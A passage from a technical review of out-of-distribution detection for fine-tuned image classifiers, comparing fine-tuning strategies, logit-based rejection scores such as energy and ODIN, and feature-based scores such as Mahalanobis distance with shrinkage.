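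Dong and colleagues propose that full fine-tuning destroys general knowledge in the backbone. A simpler explanation is that a classifier with 27% accuracy has uninformative confidence values. The paper's nearest-neighbour results help to separate the two explanations, because the nearest-neighbour score ignores the final layer. On Food-101, the untouched features had an AUROC of about 99.7%. Full fine-tuning on two images per dish lowered it to 96.0%, and it never returned to 99.7% with any number of images. So the features themselves had become worse for detecting unrelated outliers.

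On the other two sets, full fine-tuning can be worth the loss, given enough images per class. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour distance in the untouched features gave about 86%. The fully fine-tuned network scored lower with two or four images per class, the same with eight, and 90.4% with all the training images. On CIFAR-100, the untouched features gave about 71%, and full fine-tuning overtook them at eight images per class.

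With more training images, confidence on in-distribution (ID) images rose for every fine-tuning method. Confidence on outliers also rose with full fine-tuning but stayed about the same with adapters and prompts.

### Combining original and fine-tuned features

If fine-tuning adds useful information and removes some as well, a developer can keep both versions of the backbone. Dong and colleagues call their way of doing so Domain-Specific and General knowledge Fusion (DSGF). It works in four steps:

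1. Fine-tune a copy of the network as usual.
2. Pass each image through both the original and the fine-tuned backbone, giving feature vectors f_o and f_ft.
3. Join them end to end into one vector of twice the length.
4. Train a new final layer on the joined vectors for another 20 passes, then compute any rejection score from its logits or from the joined features.

For full fine-tuning on ImageNet with two images per class, this raised the average AUROC across the six scores from 73.6% to 81.1%. With four images per class, the average rose from 80.7% to 86.0%. On Food-101 with two images per dish, it rose by about six points to 98.6%, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 41.1%. The gains for adapters and prompts were smaller because those networks had lost less.

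Linear probing, the benchmark's simplest alternative to fusion, averaged 87.1% over the same six scores on ImageNet with two images per class, six points above the fused network. On Food-101, the two methods were equally good at rejection, but linear probing was more accurate. At this size, fusion mostly repairs damage that the developer could have avoided by not training the backbone. Fusion becomes more attractive as the image set grows. With 16 images per dish, the fused network had an accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 68.2% for linear probing.

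In *Enhancing anomaly detection in plant disease recognition with knowledge ensemble*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea on leaves, which are much closer to a typical specialised task. They trained classifiers on images of healthy leaves of 12 species from the PlantVillage collection and treated 26 leaf diseases as outliers. These are related outliers, since a diseased apple leaf closely resembles a healthy one. The training sets ranged from 24 images in total to about 12,000.

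This version combines scores instead of features, so it needs no extra training. It computes three scores for each image: one from the fine-tuned network's logits, one from the image's greatest similarity to any training image in the fine-tuned features, and the same similarity in the original features. It scales each score to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. The results for a vision transformer with the energy score were:

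| Method | AUROC, 2 per class | 4 per class | 8 per class | 16 per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.3% | 83.3% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Adapters | 84.4% | 83.5% | 86.8% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Visual prompts | 88.6% | 87.9% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, combined scores | 93.1% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Adapters, combined scores | 94.6% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
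| Visual prompts, combined scores | 94.4% | 94.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 99.5% |

The combination helped in every case. At 16 images per class, it cut the fully fine-tuned network's FPR95 from 21.9% to 7.8%. Much of the gain came from the original features. For adapters with two images per class, adding only the similarity in those features raised the AUROC to 93.7%.

The leaf results also weaken the case for parameter-efficient tuning. Prompts clearly beat full fine-tuning at 2 and 4 images per class, but the two were about equal from 8 onwards, and adapters did worse than full fine-tuning at 8 and 16. Some of these differences may be noise. Prompts did slightly worse with 16 images per class than with 8, and Dong and colleagues attribute such reversals in their results to the random choice of training images.

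A developer who copies the method must also fix the scaling in advance. An app that receives one photograph at a time cannot rescale its scores over a whole test set, so it would have to take the minimum and maximum from known images.

### Whether to fine-tune the backbone at all

Fort and colleagues made the best-known case for full fine-tuning. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the previous best AUROC was about 85%. A fully fine-tuned transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 96% with Mahalanobis distance and 92% with softmax confidence. The task is hard even for people, as the researchers also scored about 96% when they sorted images from the two sets by hand, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known ones.

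The rise from 85% to 96% combines the effect of fine-tuning with changes in the network and its pretraining, because the earlier record belonged to a different kind of model. When Fort and colleagues fully fine-tuned an existing ResNet-50 checkpoint, also with ImageNet-21K pretraining, it reached only 81.7%. In their most direct comparison of frozen and fine-tuned features, they gave the final layer a few labelled outliers. With one example of each outlier class, the AUROC was 88.7% on frozen features and 98.7% on fine-tuned ones. With 100 examples of each, it was 97.7% and 99.7%.

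Barkley and colleagues challenged the need for fine-tuning by reaching an AUROC of 94.3% on the same pair of datasets without it. They froze the weights of DINOv3-L, a large self-supervised transformer, and trained a small additional model on its features of the ID images, without class labels, to measure how typical a new image is. They reduced images to the lowest resolution among their small-image datasets before enlarging them, so differences in sharpness could not have made the test easier.

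That result shows that a frozen backbone can come within two points of a fine-tuned one. Barkley and colleagues did not try fine-tuning DINOv3-L, so fine-tuning might still improve it. Model size also matters a great deal. In their harder test, which used 200 ImageNet classes as the ID set and outliers chosen to resemble them, the small, base and large versions of DINOv3 had average AUROCs of 70.7%, 79.7% and 88.7% with Mahalanobis distance. The base version is closest in size to the transformers that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned.

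The benchmark by Cappio Borlino and colleagues compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same backbones. To test related outliers, they randomly split each dataset's classes into known and unknown halves. The datasets cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and common objects. With DINOv2 and nearest-neighbour distance, average AUROC rose from 79.8% for the frozen backbone to 88.6% after full fine-tuning.

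The order reversed for unrelated outliers, which the frozen network detected better. With ImageNet as the in-distribution set and scenes, textures and wildlife as the outliers, frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%. The fine-tuned network's best results with any score were an AUROC of 90.4% and an FPR95 of 41.6%.

A third set of tests changed the visual style as well as the classes, for instance by training on photographs and paintings and testing on clip art. Fine-tuning on several styles improved the AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8% but worsened the FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%. The scores of typical known and unknown images moved further apart, but the least typical known images scored so low that a threshold accepting 95% of known images also accepted more unknown ones.

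WiSE-FT is a compromise that averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks to produce a single network. An equal average improved DINOv2 from 88.6% to 89.1% on related outliers in the same style and from 74.8% to 78.6% when the style changed. For smaller transformers pretrained on ordinary ImageNet, the averaged network was considerably worse than the fine-tuned one. With a modest backbone, combining features or scores is therefore safer than averaging weights.

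The datasets in this dispute differ from small specialised ones in size, subject matter and number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and shows everyday objects that are common in large pretraining collections. The Torino benchmark comes closer, with about 80 images per model in its car set and 120 per class in its texture set, including test images. But even these sets have dozens of known classes, while an apple-leaf classifier may have five. A classifier with fewer classes needs less variety in its features, so full fine-tuning is less likely to preserve that variety.

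Results on specialised sets mostly follow the Torino pattern. On the eight sets that Yang and colleagues used, frozen features were far better at detecting unrelated outliers, while fine-tuned features were better at detecting new classes from the same subject. The leaf study is a partial exception. Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP with methods that train only the caption side and leave the image features frozen. Similarity in those features separated healthy from diseased leaves with an AUROC of 91.6% at two images per class and 95.6% at 16. The fully fine-tuned transformer, a different network, scored 78.3% and 95.7%. Frozen features can be good enough for related outliers when training images are very scarce.

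In the same experiment, the choice of out-of-distribution score made a large difference. Scoring images by how well they matched learned captions instead gave an AUROC of only 54.4% with two images per class and 75.3% with all the images. Dong and colleagues attribute the weaker results to CLIP's poor handling of plant-disease terms.

### Accuracy on shifted images is a separate question

Some studies that compare fine-tuning methods report "OOD robustness" or "OOD accuracy" but do not test rejection. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on one visual style, such as clip art, and tested it on the same classes in other styles, such as photographs, so the right answer was always a known label. Linear probing had the lowest average accuracy, 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, 73%. The five parameter-efficient methods were close to full fine-tuning.

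*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on shifted images, averaging 66.2% against 59.3%, but less accurate on unshifted ones, at 82.9% against 85.1%. The training sets had at least 20,000 images, so scarce data does not explain the result. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that full fine-tuning usually does better with a full dataset, but linear probing can do better with few images, especially when the test images are shifted.

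Neither ranking measures how well the methods reject out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A developer who reads that a method is "robust to OOD data" should check whether the test images had a correct label.

### Choosing by the number of images

The evidence favours freezing the pretrained weights when there are fewer than about eight images per class. Linear probing is the simplest option, but visual prompts are usually more accurate if the backbone is a transformer. The rejection score can be computed from the frozen features. Results with so few images depend on which ones are chosen, so it is worth comparing methods over several random selections of training images.

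Full fine-tuning becomes a reasonable choice from about eight images per class up to a hundred or so, a range that includes the dog-breed set. It should start from a trained final layer and use a small learning rate. Combining the fine-tuned network's score with the original backbone's similarity score helped at every size in the leaf study, but it requires a second network pass for every image. The benchmarks have little data between 16 images per class and several hundred, so a developer in this range should compare linear probing and full fine-tuning directly.

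With at least several hundred images per class, full fine-tuning usually gives the most accurate classifier and better rejection of new classes from the same subject. The frozen copy is still worth keeping if users may submit photographs of anything. Most of this evidence comes from vision transformers with large-scale pretraining, and an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 is likely to be worse at rejecting related outliers.

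## Rejection scores from the classifier's outputs

After fine-tuning, a developer can compute a rejection score from the logits the classifier already produces for each image. Most of these scores need little extra computation and no access to the training images. The scores differ mainly in how they combine the logits, although two need a different final layer.

### Softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy

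Write ℓ_max for the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(ℓ_max) gives

confidence = 1 / [exp(ℓ_1 − ℓ_max) + … + exp(ℓ_C − ℓ_max)]

The top class contributes 1 to the sum. Every other class's contribution shrinks rapidly as its gap to the top class grows, so the runner-up usually has the most influence. A photograph of a terrier that could be either of two breeds gets a confidence near 50%, even if it clearly shows a dog.

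Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that, with hundreds of similar classes, low confidence often means only that the exact class is hard to determine. To avoid this problem, they proposed using the maximum logit, S(x) = ℓ_max, as the score.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into an energy:

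E(x) = −T · log[exp(ℓ_1/T) + … + exp(ℓ_C/T)]

The recommended value of the temperature constant T is 1, because larger values made the score less useful. Familiar images should have low energy, so the rejection rule uses S(x) = −E(x). At T = 1, this score is at least as large as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log C, where C is the number of classes (1.6 for five classes). With so few classes, the two scores usually rank images in much the same order.

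Four invented images for a five-class classifier illustrate the differences:

| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.999 | 10 | −10.0 | 9.25 |
| B | 4, −4, −5, −6, −6 | 0.999 | 4 | −4.0 | 9.25 |
| C | 10, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.731 | 10 | −10.3 | 7.75 |
| D | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.932 | 4 | −4.1 | 4.00 |

The logits of A and B differ by a constant 6, so their softmax confidences are equal but their energies differ by 6. Image C strongly resembles two known classes, while D weakly resembles one. D appears more familiar than C by softmax confidence, but less familiar by maximum logit and energy. The last column is the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which matters for temperature scaling.

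Confidence, the largest logit ℓ_max and the energy E(x) are related by log(confidence) = ℓ_max + E(x). Liu and colleagues point out that familiar images tend to have a high ℓ_max and a low E, so the two terms partly cancel and the confidence loses useful information. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

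Averaged over six outlier sets, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 51.0% with softmax confidence and 33.0% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Energy therefore helped much more at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images than across all thresholds.

The gains from maximum logit were also uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC was 90.1% with softmax confidence and 90.2% with maximum logit. For a ResNet-50 trained on 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that gain came from images of computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On new kinds of scene, it rose only from 61% to 64%.

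Softmax confidence can help reject misclassified ID images as well as outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separated outliers from correctly classified ImageNet images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. The comparisons above hide this benefit because AUROC and FPR95 count the rejection of a misclassified ID image as a failure. In a dog-breed app, that rejection may be welcome because the app would otherwise have shown the wrong breed.

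### What the energy score assumes

Energy and maximum logit work only if outliers have smaller logits than ID images. Liu and colleagues argue that training encourages this by raising the logit of the correct class and lowering the others, which reduces the energy of the training images. They also interpret energy as a measure of probability density, so that an image with high energy would be rare in the training distribution.

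However, ordinary training does not fit such a density. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes the image's energy but not the loss. The training data also contains no outliers, so nothing in the loss directly keeps their logits small. The assumption failed for Shah's leaf classifier, where energy had an AUROC of 51.6% on cars.

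In practice, the average logit tends to stay near zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is p_c − 1 for the correct class and p_c for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the final layer's weight vectors unchanged, and that sum is small when the starting weights are small and random. Pairs like A and B, whose logits differ by a large constant, should therefore be rare, and pairs like C and D, where a close runner-up affects the scores differently, probably matter more.

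### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before the softmax:

p_c = exp(ℓ_c/T) / [exp(ℓ_1/T) + … + exp(ℓ_C/T)]

Changing the softmax temperature doesn't change the top class. With only two classes, it also doesn't change how images rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can change because a high temperature reduces the runner-up's influence on the confidence score.

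ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. For large T, their analysis shows that confidence increases with

U₁ − U₂/(2T)

where U₁ is the mean gap between the largest logit and the others, and U₂ is the mean squared gap. As T grows, the second term disappears and the mean gap determines the ranking. At T = 1,000, images C and D have confidences of 0.2012 and 0.2006. The values are almost equal, but C now ranks above D.

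This pattern can occur with real images. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, Liang and colleagues found that the "dog" logit was close to "cat" but far above "truck". An outlier also had one large logit, but its other logits were close together. Raising the temperature improved rejection until about T = 100, then made little difference.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to temperature scaling, which brings the softmax score back towards the logits, and says this insight led to maximum-logit scores. The mean gap ignores any constant shared by all the logits, so A and B remain tied. But when the average logit is near zero, the mean gap is almost proportional to the maximum logit, so they rank images similarly.

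Developers also use temperature for calibration, choosing T so that confidence matches accuracy on known images. The same T may not work well for rejection.

ODIN's full procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image x through the classifier and compute its confidence S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels.
3. Change each pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
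4. Run x̃ through the classifier and use S(x̃; T) as the rejection score.

For small ε, the change increases log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. ID images tended to have larger gradients than outliers, so their scores rose more. If the score is high enough, the classifier labels the original image as usual.

ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers. It helped much less with outliers related to the training classes. When Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, ODIN reduced the FPR95 by only two to four points, leaving it at 78% or higher.

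For the original results, the researchers also tuned the temperature and ε on images from the same outlier sets they used for testing. They held out 1,000 images from each set, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then reported results on the remaining images. A developer who doesn't know what users will submit cannot tune the method this way.

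Liang and colleagues argued that the choice of tuning set hardly mattered. For one network, the FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet was 7.5% with most tuning sets and 14.9% with the worst one, both far below the 40.7% for ordinary softmax confidence. But their tuning and test sets were similar collections of small photographs and noise.

In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani disagreed, citing an evaluation in which settings tuned on one kind of outlier did not transfer to others. They also found that ODIN's cropped test images had a black frame two pixels wide, which makes outliers easier to detect. The frame cannot explain the whole improvement, because ODIN also did well on the resized images.

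*Generalized ODIN* (2020) tunes the method without outliers. It fixes T at 1,000 and chooses the ε that gives known validation images the highest average confidence after the pixel change. However, the procedure does not check whether the chosen ε separates known images from unknown ones.

### Dropout samples and ensembles

A single classifier can be confident because of chance effects in its training. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their predictions. The networks should agree on familiar images, where the training data constrain them, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less compute by repeating one network's prediction several times, each time randomly setting some features to zero, as dropout does during training.

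An ensemble's confidence depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the highest class probability. Suppose three networks assign the same image probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Each has a confidence of 0.90, so the average confidence is also 0.90. Averaging the probabilities first gives each class 0.33, so the confidence drops to 0.33 because the networks disagree.

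Techapanurak and Okatani averaged the confidences of ten dropout samples, so their score would miss cases where the samples confidently predict different classes. They also applied dropout only at the final layer. This saves compute because the backbone runs once, but all ten samples start from the same feature vector. If the backbone gives an image of a car leaf-like features, dropout can remove some of them but cannot recover information the backbone discarded.

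Separately fine-tuned networks can learn different features, but an ensemble of five takes about five times as much training as one network and five times as much computation per image. Training several final layers on one frozen backbone takes much less computation but probably adds little. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so final layers trained on the same images end up almost identical.

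A leave-out ensemble deliberately creates disagreement among its networks. Techapanurak and colleagues describe it as dividing the known classes into groups and training each network to treat a different group as outliers. The networks' combined score was among the best at the time, but the method's developers used an outlier set to choose its settings.

### Confidence far from the training data

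Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many common networks must give high-confidence predictions on some unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks that combine ReLUs with linear layers divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

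Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α, which traces a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and re-enter it later. Since there are finitely many, the ray eventually stays in one region. From there on, the logit of class c is

ℓ_c(αx) = α(v_c · x) + a_c

where v_c and a_c are fixed for that region. The gap between the top class k and another class j is

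α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

For almost every direction, the first term is positive and grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v_c in any region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows the growth but does not stop it. Maximum logit and energy can fail in the same way, because if v_k · x is positive, the largest logit also grows without limit and the input appears more and more familiar.

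Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Pixel values in a car photograph have the same range as those in a leaf photograph, so the car photograph isn't far along such a ray. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that confidence will fall for unfamiliar inputs, but doesn't predict high confidence for any particular photograph.

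Their experiments support this distinction. They multiplied random noise by α until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median α required was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of the resulting pixel values fell outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, confidence still exceeded 95% for 99.9% of the images. Extreme confidence is therefore possible within the valid range, at least for artificial images.

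Results were less extreme on natural outliers. The same classifier had a mean confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and between 73.8% and 80.0% on four sets of natural outliers. Confidence on the outliers was worryingly high but still usually lower than on known images, with AUROCs from 85.0% to 87.2%.

### Cosine similarity and sigmoid outputs

A developer who can retrain the final layer has two more options that need no outliers. The first compares directions in feature space. Techapanurak and colleagues replace the logit of class c with the cosine of the angle between the feature vector z and the class's weight vector:

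cos θ_c = (w_c · z) / (‖w_c‖ ‖z‖)

The network also computes a positive scale s from z. During training, a softmax over s · cos θ_c gives the class probabilities, and the loss is the usual one. The rejection score is the largest cos θ_c, not multiplied by s.

The reason for leaving out s comes from a decomposition in *Generalized ODIN*:

P(class | ID, image) = P(class and ID | image) / P(ID | image)

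An ordinary classifier learns only the left-hand side. For an outlier, both terms on the right should be small, but their ratio can still be large. Without outliers in training, the data do not determine how to separate the two terms, so the separation depends on the network's design. In a cosine layer, s can adjust how concentrated the probabilities are on one class, so the cosine can measure how well the image matches that class.

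The cosine score depends only on the direction of the feature vector z, while the energy score also counts a longer z as evidence that the input is familiar. Doubling the length of z doubles the logits, apart from their bias terms, but leaves the cosines unchanged. Which score works better depends on whether outliers for a given backbone have shorter feature vectors or point in different directions.

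The second option gives each class its own sigmoid output:

q_c = 1 / [1 + exp(−ℓ_c)]

Each sigmoid output q_c is trained as a separate yes-or-no classifier, such as one for whether a leaf has scab, and the score is the largest q_c. The outputs need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. With logits of −2, −7, −7, −7 and −7, the softmax confidence is 97%, but the largest sigmoid output is 12%.

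The largest sigmoid output ranks images in the same order as the largest logit, so the benefit has to come from training. With separate outputs, adding a constant to all the logits changes the loss, so training controls their absolute level. This change raised the AUROC of Shah's leaf classifier on cars from 48.2% to 75.1%, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 94.2%. However, the only "no" examples for scab are other leaves, so nothing in training requires the "scab" output to be low for a car.

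### Comparisons on fine-tuned networks and across training objectives

Techapanurak and Okatani also compared several of these scores in their tests on held-out dog breeds and dishes. With the fine-tuned networks, the AUROCs were:

| Score | New dog breeds | New dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| Softmax confidence, calibrated temperature | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Ten dropout samples | 89.8% | 84.7% |
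| ODIN tuned without outliers | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Cosine layer | 94.1% | 85.7% |

The cosine layer improved results on dogs by five points, well beyond the variation between runs, but its gain on food was small. Dropout made little difference. Without outlier tuning, ODIN did worse than plain softmax confidence on both datasets, so its original results are a poor guide to its performance on fine-tuned classifiers.

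The cosine layer also reduced classification accuracy. Across the five image sets in the same study, the drop ranged from about one percentage point on dogs and food to about four on cars, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.7%. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a standard network for classification and using the cosine network only for rejection, but running both doubles the computation.

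Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether other training losses produce better rejection than the usual cross-entropy. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, with five runs for each loss and dataset. The three alternatives were:

- Prototype loss learns one vector per class and trains each image's features to lie close to the right one.
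- Average-precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images.
- Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

For the first two and for cross-entropy, they scored images by softmax confidence or by entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. For triplet loss, they used the distance to the nearest training image. The mean AUROCs were:

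| ID set and outliers | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Average precision | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, related | 88.2% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 91.0% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100, related | 80.9% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 80.5% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-200, related | 83.5% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet-200, unrelated | 91.2% | 89.7% | 90.5% | 84.7% |

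None of the other three losses was consistently better than cross-entropy. Triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 68.1% classification accuracy on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default of the four.

The study did not include cosine or sigmoid layers. Prototype loss is the closest relative of the cosine layer, because both compare features with class vectors, but the scoring differed in an important way. The softmax input for a prototype m_c is

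−τ‖z − m_c‖² = −τ‖z‖² + 2τ(m_c · z) − τ‖m_c‖²

where τ here is a fixed scale, not a rejection threshold. The first term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it and leaves an ordinary linear layer. An image far from every prototype can still get a high confidence. The modest prototype results therefore say little about the cosine score, which skips the softmax when rejecting images.

The comparison is also limited for small specialised sets because its ID sets had hundreds or thousands of images per class, and the study did not test fine-tuning on scarce data. It also used validation outliers, kept separate from the test images, to choose between confidence and entropy. One choice between two scores is a much smaller advantage than ODIN's original tuning.

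### Cost and settings

The options differ considerably in how much work they require:

| Method | Computation per image | Settings besides the threshold | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy at T = 1 | One pass | None | None |
| High temperature | One pass | T | None |
| ODIN | Two forward passes and one backward pass | T and ε | None |
| Dropout at the final layer | One backbone pass, several final-layer passes | Dropout rate, number of samples | Dropout during training |
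| Ensemble | One pass per network | Number of networks | Several full trainings |
| Cosine layer | One pass | None | New final layer |
| Sigmoid outputs | One pass | None | New loss |

A developer with a trained classifier can save the logits for a validation set and compare softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy without running the network again. If the comparison includes outliers, they should come from different collections than the outliers in the final test. ODIN is hard to justify for a small fine-tuned classifier because it needs extra computation and performs poorly unless it is tuned on outliers.

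Sigmoid outputs are worth trying when a new classifier has few classes, as in the leaf task, and a cosine layer is worth trying when new breeds or species are the main concern. The evidence for each comes from only a few specialised image sets, so the developer should also train an ordinary softmax version for comparison.

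## Rejection scores from the network's features

The logits contain only part of what the backbone computes. In a five-class network, a change to the feature vector that is orthogonal to all five weight vectors leaves every logit the same, so no score computed from the logits can detect the change.

Feature-based scores measure how far an image's feature vector lies from those of the training images, without using the classifier's decision. After fine-tuning, the developer runs the training images through the backbone once and stores their features or a summary of them. The basic versions need no outlier images or retraining, but a small training set may give a poor estimate of how the features of known classes vary.

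### Mahalanobis distance

The features of known images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift of two units can be ordinary in one direction and unusual in another. Euclidean distance treats both shifts alike, whereas Mahalanobis distance measures each shift relative to the usual spread in its direction.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace its use for rejecting images to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. The method computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix that all classes share:

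Σ = (1/N) · Σ_i (z_i − μ_{y_i})(z_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

The sum runs over the N training images, where z_i is the feature vector of image i and y_i is its class. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the variance of one feature around the class averages, and the other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. The squared distance to class c is

MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the rejection score is minus the smallest of these distances. The nearest class need not be the label that the classifier returns. Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers and used some outliers to weight them. Most later work uses only the features just before the final layer, which removes that step.

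Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the class average is at the origin. The point (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4²/4 = 4, and the point (0, 2) has one of 2²/0.25 = 16. So (0, 2) is the more unusual point by Mahalanobis distance, even though (4, 0) is farther from the average by Euclidean distance.

The same calculation works for any covariance matrix after a rotation. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as

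MD_c(z) = (u_1 · (z − μ_c))²/λ_1 + … + (u_d · (z − μ_c))²/λ_d

where d is the number of features, u_1 to u_d are perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of Σ) and λ_1 to λ_d are the variances along them (its eigenvalues). Directions with little variance get the most weight.

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary less, which can be very useful. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for manufacturing defects in the 15 categories of MVTec AD, which have at most a few hundred defect-free training images each. They kept an ImageNet network frozen and fitted one mean and one covariance matrix to the features of each category. At the best layer, the AUROC was 96.7% with Mahalanobis distance and 82.9% with Euclidean distance. Scaling each feature by its own variance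 but ignoring correlations gave 85.1%. The directions in which normal images varied least were the most useful for detecting defects.

### Too few images for the covariance

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so their covariance matrix Σ has 2,048 rows and columns. With 1,000 training images in 10 classes, Σ has a rank of at most 990, so the images vary around their class means in at most 990 independent directions. Each image can add one direction, but the deviations within a class add up to zero, which reduces the maximum by one per class. The estimated variance is zero in the other 1,058 or more directions, so Σ has no inverse and the distance formula, which divides by the variance, can't be computed.

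Some software substitutes a pseudoinverse, which leaves the zero-variance directions out of the sum, so an outlier that differs from a class average only in those directions gets a distance of zero. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) warns that the pseudoinverse may harm rejection. Its experiments use text, but the algebra is the same for images. A classifier fine-tuned on five examples per class did poorly at rejection when the covariance was estimated from 60 examples.

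Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class makes the shortage worse. A matrix estimated from 85 photographs of a dog breed has rank at most 84. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives this as a reason to share one matrix, since sharing multiplies the number of usable images by the number of classes. Sharing requires assuming that features spread in the same way in every class, so the score allows the same variation for a breed with varied coats as for a uniform one.

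An estimated covariance matrix can be very inaccurate even when it is invertible. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and a developer estimates it from 4,096 images, twice the number of features. For normally distributed features, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. Sampling error alone would then make the distance weight some directions more than 30 times as heavily as others.

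The error also makes new images look more unusual than training images. The average squared distance over the training images always equals the number of features, 2,048, while the average over new ID images in this example is about 4,096. A threshold based on the training images would therefore reject nearly every new leaf or dog, so the developer needs to set it using held-out images.

Fine-tuning adds to the problem by pulling together the features of training images in the same class. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that this often happens with training images but not with test images. A covariance matrix computed from the fine-tuning images can therefore underestimate how much features vary among new images of the same classes, even when there are many fine-tuning images.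 A frozen backbone avoids this bias.

### Shrinkage, fewer dimensions and a global covariance

Shrinkage blends the estimated matrix with one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ · (tr(Σ)/d) · I

Here tr(Σ)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Any positive ρ makes the zero variances positive and the matrix invertible. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for the ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, so the developer can choose ρ from the training features alone.

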